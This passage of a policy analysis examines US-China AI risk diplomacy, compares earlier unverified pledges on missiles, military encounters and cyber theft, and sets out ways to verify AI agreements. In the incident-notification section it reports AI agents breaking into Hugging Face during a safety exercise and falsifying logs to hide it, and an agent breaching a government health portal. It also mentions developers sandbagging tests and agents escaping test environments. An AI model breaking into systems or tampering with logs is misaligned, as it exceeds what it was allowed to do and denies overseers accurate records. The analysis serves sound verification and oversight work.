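Asia Society attributes the failure to an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people with power. Running an agreement would require technical evaluation, national-security review, an assessment of the industrial consequences, diplomacy and access to the top leadership, and no agency in either country has all of these.

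The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to Biden's AI Safety Institute, has the most expertise in testing models in the United States. It cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. Lucero thought the Biden administration had probably concluded that it lacked the authority to regulate private uses of AI. He expected a general AI law to stall in Congress, and he thought two 2024 Supreme Court decisions suggested that the courts might treat code as protected speech. An American delegate in Geneva could not have promised that American companies would follow a rule, let alone admit Chinese inspectors.

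China had stronger AI regulation than the United States but no better body for inspecting AI systems. Lucero noted in 2024 that the only binding national rules on AI came from the Cyberspace Administration and mainly concerned content, such as whether a chatbot's answers conform to Communist Party positions. According to Asia Society, the foreign ministry has neither the rank nor the budget to direct the regulators, and the armed forces follow AI through a separate channel. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared only in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutes and does not itself test models.

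Singer says the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva, but Asia Society says the meeting sorely lacked them. The White House's list of participating agencies supports Asia Society in at least one respect, because it did not include the Energy Department. In April 2024, a month before the meeting, the department's nuclear security agency had begun testing models from the American developer Anthropic in a top-secret setting, to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. It was the only part of the government doing such classified work regularly.

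Both countries had officials who understood verification. On 6 November 2023, nine days before the Woodside summit, Mallory Stewart, the State Department's senior arms control official, met Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, in Washington. The presidents assigned the AI talks to other officials. In July 2024 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, announced that Beijing had suspended further arms control consultations because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

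The lack of offices is a weaker obstacle than it looks, because governments can create them once they have something to verify. The United States set up its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, the month after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, to carry out the treaty's inspections. Asia Society concedes that governments built their nuclear agencies only after the technology had changed the competition between states. The mismatch explains why the Geneva channel produced so little and was so easy to abandon, but it explains much less about why the two sides did not ask for verification.

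### A president with 65 days left

Biden met Xi in Lima 65 days before Trump's inauguration, too late to conclude a verified agreement. New START took about a year to negotiate and ten more months to enter into force, and a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Biden could have signed a political commitment with some checks, but Trump would have been free to ignore it, and Xi had little reason to reveal anything in exchange for a promise that might last two months.

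Election timing does not excuse the lack of verification provisions in the two earlier statements. The Woodside summit took place almost a year before the 2024 US election, and Biden was still running for a second term during the Geneva talks.

Chinese and American accounts of what happened next differ in emphasis. The Fudan analysis says that after Trump took office in early 2025, the second round never reached the agenda and the dialogue came to a standstill. Asia Society agrees that the Geneva channel did not survive the transition, nor did Seth Center's post as the State Department's technology envoy. But it mainly blames the Americans for staffing the channel with generalists from the White House and the State Department instead of using an institution with its own technical capacity and authority. A permanent office might have continued the work from one president to the next, as the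 offices behind New START did through three changes of administration.

Each account leaves out the months after August 2024, when Biden's officials could have held the second round of talks that Sullivan and Wang Yi had agreed on. The dialogue had already stalled before the change of administration ended it.

### What was still in the way in 2026

The 2026 agreements help test these explanations because some of the conditions had changed. Trump had more than two years left in office, and Bessent, who led the American side, was a member of the cabinet. The September arrangements still did not provide for verification, which suggests that the president's approaching departure was not the main reason the Lima statement lacked it.

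The dispute over chips was still unsettled, but it had also become easier to keep apart from the talks. In May, Washington eased controls on chips such as the H200 while keeping strict limits on the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, according to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from DigiChina at Stanford University. In New York in September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept export controls out of it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Beijing agreed to an incident channel within a week. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Xi still met Trump three days later. China now seems willing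 to talk about AI risks while the controls remain, which it was reluctant to do in Geneva, but it has given no sign that it would accept inspection while they remain.

There was still no rule. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. The protocol that Bessent described in May was even less suited to mutual checking. As the Fudan analysis observed, he presented it as a way to keep advanced models from terrorists and criminals, and it placed no limits on what either state could do with its own models. Bessent also spoke again of first steps. In his November speech, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the need to manage risks in new areas would grow as the technology advanced, but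 that the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

Secrecy had probably become a greater obstacle, since Washington now classified the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous. Trump also raised a political objection that Biden's officials had not. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, and a verification scheme with China could easily be described that way.

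The offices were no better organised. The Treasury Department has little experience of AI, and Asia Society expected Bessent's small staff to be stretched. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because of his earlier work for Anthropic. In June administration officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented the executive order. On the Chinese side, He Lifeng is responsible for finance and trade, and the Cyberspace Administration answers to a different senior leader, Cai Qi.

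Asia Society expected the two countries to need at least one to two years to set up technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, beginning with the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biology. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that for the incident channel, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

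## How earlier unverified pledges between the two countries fared

Before they turned to AI, the United States and China had made each other several unverified pledges, covering the aiming of nuclear missiles, encounters between warships and aircraft, and the theft of trade secrets by hackers. Such pledges can affect what a government does even without any arrangement to check them, but the results varied, largely because of where evidence of a breach would appear.

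### Missiles aimed at the ocean

The nuclear pledge copied an American agreement with Russia. In a declaration in Moscow on 14 January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would "direct the detargeting of strategic nuclear missiles" by 30 May (White House, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1994). According to a Pentagon report of 31 May, summarised in FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News*, the Americans aimed their 500 Minuteman III missiles at the oceans because the computers in that older model always need a target setting. The newer Trident and Peacekeeper missiles held no targeting data.

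Nobody could confirm that Russia had done the same. *Strategic Detargeting*, a 1994 commentary in The Moscow Times, noted that the two countries had not let outside observers check the new settings. Targets are stored as data in a guidance computer, so satellite images can't show whether they have changed. An inspector would have had to read the computer, and neither side would want the other to learn its war plan that way.

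Even reading the missiles' guidance computers would have settled little, because crews could retarget the missiles in "seconds to minutes", according to FAS, so a reading could have been out of date within minutes. By contrast, when a New START inspector counted the reentry vehicles on a missile, the count stayed accurate for the rest of the day, because a crew needs many hours to change the load.

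Supporters of the 1994 pledge argued that a missile launched by accident would no longer hit a strategic target. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) reports that Bruce Blair, who had brought the Perimeter system to American attention in 1993, replied that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically revert to its previous target. If he was right, the pledge's one practical benefit did not apply to Russian missiles, the ones that worried Americans most.

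Clinton wanted the same pledge from China. The Americans had tried to get it before President Jiang Zemin visited Washington in October 1997, according to the New York Times report *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* (Erlanger, 1998). China insisted on pairing it with a mutual promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States had always rejected such promises, partly because it judged them meaningless and unverifiable, an objection that also applied to the pledge it wanted from China.

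Jiang gave way, and on 27 June 1998 the two presidents announced the pledge in Beijing. The White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) covers it in one sentence, which states that the two countries "will not target strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control at each other". Jiang's wording, as the USC US-China Institute records it, was almost identical, and the two governments' wording would match again in Lima.

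According to Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*, Clinton claimed that the pledge "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental nuclear launch. This was wrong, because detargeting changes where a missile would land but does not prevent an accidental launch. Ten days after the announcement, the Pentagon said that nobody had worked out the details and that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994. The United States therefore had nothing to change. The CIA estimated that China had about 13 missiles aimed at the United States, and there is no public evidence on whether it re-aimed them.

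At the same summit, the two governments came closer to verification by agreeing on practices for "end-use visits", in which American officials would see how Chinese buyers were using high-technology exports. Two weeks earlier, Erlanger reported, Chinese officials had objected that mandatory inspections after delivery would violate their sovereignty. They accepted a version of the visits because the agreement also set the terms on which China could buy the goods. The detargeting pledge gave China nothing comparable in return for access.

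### Encounters at sea and in the air

A second set of promises concerned ships and aircraft. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 set up annual meetings of officers from the two countries to promote safety and avoid incidents at sea, but it gave them no rules to apply. Rules came in November 2014, when the two defence ministries signed two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and the other on how crews should behave when they meet. In September 2015 they added annexes on air-to-air safety and crisis communications, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015).

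Conduct under these arrangements is easy to observe because both crews are present and usually film each other. If a Chinese fighter flies too close, the American crew knows at once, and the Pentagon can publish the video. The two governments still dispute who was at fault and whether the other side should have been there.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew for 11 days. Diplomats ended the crisis by agreeing on the wording of an American letter. The officers responsible for the maritime agreement did not hold a special meeting about the collision until September. In September 2018, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur in the South China Sea, although the 2014 rules covered such encounters. In October 2023, the Pentagon said that Chinese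 aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts in two years, more than in the previous decade.

The channels also tended to close when they were most needed. China cancelled the maritime consultations, among other talks, in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing seems to regard taking such calls as a concession, which makes a crisis line unreliable.

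The rules may have prevented some accidents. The two militaries had no fatal collision in the two decades after 2001, though nobody can say how many pilots kept their distance because of an annex. But the rules did not stop dangerous flying when Chinese commanders wanted to discourage American patrols, and they expanded little. In 2015 the United States gave priority to a mechanism for notifying each other of ballistic missile launches. The two countries still had none in September 2024, when China chose to give Washington some notice of a long-range test over the Pacific. The 2015 annex covered crisis communications, and after the summit of September 2026 China's foreign ministry announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on the same subject, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

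### The promise to stop stealing trade secrets

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The pledge still allowed spying for national security. They also set up a hotline for disputes and a ministerial dialogue to review how quickly each side answered the other's requests about malicious activity. The dialogue was to meet by the end of the year and twice a year after that.

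The cyber pledge had a rule and a forum, and the Americans had made clear there might be consequences. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on people and companies that profited from such theft. Nine days before the summit he spoke of "countervailing actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat*, a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, that sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit, and that Beijing sent a senior Communist Party official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

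The pledge included no inspections, but a private company was already counting. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 hacking groups that the American security firm suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it found 262 network compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network, and 182 of them were in the United States. Segal and Laskai and Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* give FireEye's figures for particular months:

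| Month | Active compromises | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | A report by Mandiant, later part of FireEye, exposed a Chinese military hacking unit |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | The American indictments came the next month |
| July 2015 | 40 | The pledge was two months away |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | Eight months had passed since the pledge |

These figures count the intrusions under way in each month, so an intrusion that lasted a year is counted twelve times, and the monthly figures add up to far more than 262. A fall could therefore mean fewer intrusions or shorter ones.

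### Why the intrusions fell

The pledge at first looked like a success, but breaches had begun to fall before it was made. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, said that China appeared to be keeping its word and that breaches had fallen by 90 per cent in two years. Nearly half of the fall between April 2014 and May 2016 had happened by July 2015, before the pledge. A longer extract of the same report on NDTV puts the sharpest drop in the summer before the summit.

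FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one part of a change that had begun more than a year earlier. It attributed the change to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which brought scattered hacking units under central control, to public exposure of their work, and to American pressure. It suspected that China might have arranged the further drop before Xi's visit to avoid embarrassment during the trip.

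Segal and Laskai add that, before making the pledge, Beijing may have already decided to move commercial espionage from easily detected military units to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. The count would then have fallen partly because FireEye could no longer see the intrusions.

The data cannot separate these explanations. A government preparing to sign a pledge may well start complying before the signing, so a fall in August 2015 could equally be an effect of the agreement or of the threatened sanctions that led to it. At most, one can say that the text gave Beijing a respectable way to yield to pressure.

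### The American charges of breach

Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye still saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Whether these break-ins violated the pledge depended on motive. One group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, and these could help a missile programme as easily as a commercial competitor. FireEye wrote that it could not settle such cases without seeing what the thieves did with the data. It also doubted that the Chinese government directed all 72 groups to the same degree, and the pledge covers only theft that a government carries out or *knowingly* supports.

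Trump's administration at first continued the talks through a Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, which he and Xi set up at Mar-a-Lago in April 2017, according to ChinaFile's *Cyber Norms in U.S.-China Relations* (2017). In 2018 American agencies differed somewhat on whether China was keeping the 2015 agreement. That spring the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) claimed that China had violated it, in a report that helped to justify new tariffs. In July the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was well outside the agreement but that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015 (a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post).

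In its *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018), USTR alleged that Chinese cyber theft was becoming more frequent and sophisticated. It also noted that the Chinese government had dismissed its original findings in a white paper and called the American response "trade bullyism". In December 2018, US prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to the Ministry of State Security with breaking into companies that store and manage other firms' data. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein quoted the 2015 pledge and said that the alleged hacking violated it.

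Joyce's version is probably the most accurate, because he had access to intelligence that FireEye lacked and, unlike the trade office, had no tariffs to defend. China seems to have cut back its hacking for two or three years, then resumed on a smaller scale with better hackers. Segal and Laskai suggest that the trade war may have contributed to the resumption, since Chinese officials had little left to gain from restraint once the tariffs and investment limits were in place.

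### Why outsiders could watch

The hackers left evidence on their victims' computers. Those computers were mostly in the United States and belonged to companies that were free to hire an investigator, so FireEye did not need Beijing's permission to examine them. It attributed intrusions from clues such as the malware's language settings, the hours the hackers worked and the infrastructure they used.

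FireEye's figures also went back more than two years before the pledge, so there was a baseline to compare with. Several competing firms were looking for the same intruders, and each had a commercial reason to publish what it found. Prosecutors could then test some of the evidence to the standard of an indictment, and none of this work required the two governments to agree.

FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks and counted only detected intrusions, so a hacker who had become more careful looked the same in its figures as one who had stopped. An agreed inspection would have reduced this bias.

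Detargeting is the opposite case, because all the evidence is inside the other side's missiles. The Lima sentence closely resembles detargeting, since outsiders also cannot see the people and equipment that would show who decides on a nuclear launch.

### Norms and false comfort

The best argument for such statements is that they give later accusations something to refer to. Before 2015, Beijing could reply that all states spy, and after Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance many people agreed. After 2015, Rosenstein could cite a promise Xi had made in person. China also accepted the distinction between commercial and security espionage in agreements with Australia, Canada and Britain, and in a G20 statement. War on the Rocks makes a related point about confidence-building measures, which are unlikely to deter an aggressor but may give early warning when a rival departs from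 the behavior both sides expect.

Unverified promises have also accompanied large changes in conduct. In 1991 and 1992, George H. W. Bush, Mikhail Gorbachev and Yeltsin announced parallel nuclear reductions with no means of checking them. Susan Koch notes that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, faster than at any other time. How far the Soviet Union and then Russia carried out their part remains uncertain, which is roughly what one should expect when each government had to guess what the other had done.

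Critics answer that a leader can present a promise as a fact. Waller (1997) challenged the Clinton administration's claims that no nuclear missiles were targeted on the United States in *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative*, testimony to a House subcommittee. The administration could vouch for its own missiles but had only Yeltsin's word for Russia's. A year later, in Beijing, Clinton made the still larger claim about accidental launches.

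The pledges seem to have given false comfort mostly to the public. American officials conceded to Erlanger that detargeting would barely slow a nuclear exchange, and the armed forces did not relax because of it. After the cyber pledge, the government kept investigating and indicting people. A government that watched less closely because of a promise it could not check would be in more danger, but there is no sign that the United States did so in any of these cases. Sullivan was more careful in Lima than Clinton had been in Beijing, and did not claim that the sentence had removed an immediate danger.

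## Monitoring that would have given the talks on AI risk substance

Outsiders could check compliance with the 2015 cyber pledge because Chinese hackers left traces on computers in the United States. The American wording from Woodside referred to a need to address the risks of advanced AI, which gave outsiders no specific commitment to check. The two governments could have turned that wording into a rule by promising to tell each other about serious AI incidents, compare tests of new models before release, or declare their largest training runs, the long computations that produce a model.

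| Possible rule | What each side would declare | What the other side could observe | Where the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify serious incidents | Each incident, soon after discovery | Intrusions into its own and other countries' computers | Incidents that stay inside a laboratory |
| Exchange tests before release | Methods, or results for each model | The released model, if anyone can download it | Unreleased versions, and weak testing |
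| Declare large training runs | Site, dates, chips, total operations | Buildings, power supply and cooling | What the chips compute |

### Notifying serious incidents

The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 comes close to the notification rule. Bessent, who had proposed the channel, spoke of the value of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press).

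But a channel only lets the two governments send messages, and neither has published a promise to do so. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, found no definition of an incident in the White House fact sheet, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what the two sides would tell each other. In November Bessent spoke of prompt notices about serious incidents, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), his published remarks gave no start date or procedure for handling an alert.

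The missing rule would need a trigger, and the experts VOA interviewed proposed different ones. Paul Triolo suggested the trigger might be an autonomous agent, an AI program that carries out tasks by itself, accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as subjects for later talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

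Two incidents in 2026 show how much the choice of trigger matters. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo's trigger would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not the Australian breach, which happened outside the US and China. Chan's would probably cover neither, since VOA's account of the incidents mentions no damage as serious as a hospital closure.

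Harm is also an awkward trigger because nobody can measure it in the first few hours, while an engineer can usually establish much sooner that an agent entered a system without permission. A workable trigger might therefore be any unauthorised entry, in any country, by an AI system that a company in China or the United States developed or was running. The governments would have to exclude trivial cases, perhaps by covering only the most capable models or intrusions above a certain size.

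Triolo thought each government would first need to require companies to report incidents. In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 already obliges developers to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. The act defines such incidents mostly by death, injury or a raised risk of catastrophe, so the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified. China sets much shorter deadlines, but for cybersecurity incidents. Since November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration has given network operators four hours to report a serious one, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. Those rules suit companies reporting attacks on their own networks better than companies reporting attacks by their models.

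The United States could more easily choose an office to receive notices. The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center is staffed around the clock and has long exchanged formatted notices with Moscow, though it would need technical staff from an agency such as CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, to interpret a message about an AI agent. China has no obvious counterpart, since its foreign ministry cannot direct the regulators who would have to act on a notice. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, which a message to a ministry would not guarantee. Since Beijing has often declined calls in a crisis, written notices that need no reply would be safer than a telephone line.

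The July attack also shows why the deadline should run from discovery. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI found on the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out. A deadline counted from the attack could not have worked, but a 24-hour deadline counted from discovery would have produced an alert by 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

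So the victim may well know about an attack before the culprit does, which would make a right to ask as valuable as a duty to tell. A government whose networks had been entered by an unknown agent would send the details, and the other government would have to question its developers and answer within, say, 48 hours. The ministerial dialogue of 2015 was supposed to review how quickly each government answered such requests. An explanation of the agents' motive could come later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its view of the apparent motive on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

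A rule requiring the two countries to report AI incidents to each other could be partly checked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China reports 12 incidents in a year and American investigators independently trace 10 to Chinese systems. If six are on both lists, China reported 60% of the incidents the Americans found. If it reported about the same share of all incidents, its 12 reports suggest a total of about 20. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate of 20 would probably be too low, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

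The check fails when an agent escapes its test environment but stays inside the company's own network, because the escape leaves no record abroad. It also fails when a government passes off its own hacking as the work of a runaway agent. After the log-tampering in July, even an honest developer might unknowingly hand over a false account. Triolo thought an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods but would last only if both sides protected sensitive information.

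*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September that governments should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He wanted them to then build systems for verifying each other's commitments, and only after that a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with alerts instead. That is defensible, because a true warning helps the recipient even if nobody can verify that the sender reports everything.

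### Exchanging tests before release

The exchange of best practices that Bessent expects would at least cover testing methods. The two governments could also report results for each model, or let each other run the tests.

The two countries test for different things. Asia Society reports that in the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their advanced models. The government also encourages developers of the most capable systems to give it up to 30 days of pre-release access for the classified cyber test that Trump ordered in June 2026. China's tests are compulsory but concentrate on content. A technical standard of February 2024 calls for providers to put at least 1,000 sampled questions to a model and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent. American officials would learn almost nothing from a Chinese pass about whether a model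 could help somebody attack a power grid.

Asia Society considers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks perhaps the easiest subject for an early technical exchange, because neither government wants third parties to gain abilities in these fields. China's AI Safety Governance Framework also lists misuse in nuclear, biological and chemical fields. As a precedent for sharing methods, the US nuclear security agency and Anthropic jointly developed classifiers, programs that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and are sharing the methodology with other American developers through an industry body. Cyber abilities would be a much harder place to start, because the US complains about Chinese hacking of infrastructure and about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's.

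If the two sides agreed to report results on a set of biological tests, whether anyone could check the reports would depend on how the developer releases the model. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so an American laboratory can download a model and repeat the test. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 without any help from Beijing. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and don't offer their services in China, so a Chinese tester would have to rely on what the Americans reported. The American results would therefore be harder to check, contrary to the usual complaint about Chinese secrecy, and Beijing could fairly ask for something in return.

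Even with open weights, a tester needs to know that the developer released the same model it tested. When the developer submits its results, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters them. Anyone who downloaded the model could then recompute the hash and compare. If the model stays on the developer's servers, outsiders have only the developer's word that the hash belongs to the version answering their questions.

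Test results can also mislead when everyone is honest. If a model fails a dangerous task in all of 100 attempts, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its true success rate is below about 3 per cent. A criminal who tried a thousand times could still succeed up to about 30 times. Better prompts or extra tools often get more out of the same model, so two laboratories can reach different results without either cheating. A developer that wants a low score can put little effort into the test. Each side would also hesitate to show the other its test questions, because a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass.

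A rule that only required testing before release would also come too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. A better rule would cover the conditions of the test, such as whether the agents could reach the internet. No foreign government could observe those conditions without an inspector in the building.

### Declaring large training runs

The obvious candidate for a declaration threshold is the 10²⁶ operations set in Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Each government would declare every training run above that number, giving the site, the dates, the type and number of chips, and, once the run ended, the total operations.

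| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 90 days × 86,400 seconds | 7.8 million seconds |
| Speed needed | 10²⁶ ÷ 7.8 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second |
| Chips needed | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | About 37,000 |
| Power needed | 37,000 × 1.4 kilowatts | About 51 megawatts |

The example assumes that a chip achieves 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. This is about 35 per cent of the peak speed of the Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which is just under 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 30.84 million chip-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which works out at 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, close to the assumed rate.

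The power figure is also sound. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but an eight-chip server is rated at about 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, because its other components also draw power. Cooling and networking bring the total to roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Over 90 days the site would use about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

The length of the run is the weakest assumption. A developer could finish in 30 days with 110,000 chips and about 154 megawatts, or take a year with 9,000 chips and 13 megawatts. Newer chips also reduce the number of chips and the power needed. Nvidia's Blackwell generation has about two and a half times the peak speed of the H100, so at the same efficiency a 90-day run would need around 15,000 chips and perhaps 30 megawatts.

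### What satellites and power data show

A 50-megawatt data centre is hard to hide because it needs a substation, rows of cooling units and usually backup generators, all of which show up in commercial satellite images. Infrared sensors can also pick up its waste heat. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated the capacity of large American data centres from images of their cooling equipment and from building permits. Analysts can study images of Chinese data centres in the same way, but they would have fewer public permits to compare them with.

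A data centre that trains large models may draw no more power than an ordinary industrial site, and many data centres used for other work draw as much. From the air, a building that trains a model looks like one that answers chatbot questions or stores video.

Electricity data would give a clue to whether a site is training a model or serving users. In a training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, and Meta reported that this could make a site's power draw jump suddenly by tens of megawatts. Power use at a site that serves users tends to follow the hours when people are awake. But a foreign government would need detailed readings from the grid operator to see the difference, and the site's operator can hide the pattern by running meaningless computations during the pauses.

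Knowing a site's power is much more useful for ruling out a large training run than for confirming one. A five-megawatt site with H100 chips would need about two and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so an analyst could ignore it unless it was working with other sites. For a 50-megawatt site, the analyst can conclude only that the run was possible. The United States was in much the same position after New START's inspections stopped.

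### Checks inside the data centre

Researchers have worked for several years on the remaining question of what the chips compute. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024), describes ten methods, sorts them by how much each depends on the other side's consent or on rules about hardware, and lists ways of evading each one.

Monitoring would start with chip records, because few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. If governments knew how many chips each country had received, they could compare that number with the number at declared sites. The records have large gaps. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That median would be enough for nearly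 four of the runs in the example. American records also don't cover the chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make.

A trusted server can check a chip's location remotely by timing its response. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that responds within five milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server. According to Reuters, Nvidia had built optional software on this principle by December 2025. The software helps an exporter track its own chips, but Chinese buyers already worry about hidden functions in American hardware and are unlikely to welcome it.

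When a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre in a third country, it is unclear who should declare the run. Cloud providers have to know who their customers are to apply the American rule of November 2026 on such rentals, and a declaration rule would depend on the same records. According to Global Times, China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the American rule, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept those records as evidence against China.

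Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site, much as they counted reentry vehicles under New START. Finding out what the chips had computed would be harder. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that the chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, match their fingerprints to the developer's record, and repeat a small part of the computation to see whether they got the same result.

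As with New START's missiles, inspectors need to check only a small sample if they choose the chips at random. If the developer had used a tenth of the chips for an undeclared run, a sample of 44 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it had used one chip in a hundred, the inspectors would need to sample 459 for the same chance. Shavit's method assumes that nobody can tamper with the recording function and that the inspectors know about every chip, so it too depends on chip records.

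The fullest treatment is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. They looked at computing that uses thousands of high-end chips and identified six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips;
- taps on the network cables that connect them;
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power draw;
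- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- intelligence work.

The cable taps and sensors are separate from the chips, so China would not have to trust reports from American chips. Using several layers also helps because one layer can catch violations that another misses. If each of the six layers missed half of all violations and their failures were independent, together they would miss one in 64. But failures are rarely fully independent, and a state that tampered with the inspectors' equipment might defeat several layers at once.

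Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in this way, but many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. They also want safeguards to stop anyone from abusing the monitoring system to concentrate power. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin School report by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, argues that the political chances of an agreement can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. If both papers are right, research on verification has to come before diplomacy.

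| Method | Needs the other side's consent? | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | In use |
| Chip sales records | Partly | They exist, with gaps for smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
| Chip location checks | Yes, from the chip's owner | Optional commercial software |
| Counting chips on site | Yes | The technique is simple, but no agreement allows it |
| Checking what chips computed | Yes | Research, with much of the equipment still to build |
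| Whistleblowers | No, but they need legal protection | Possible now in the United States, dangerous in China |

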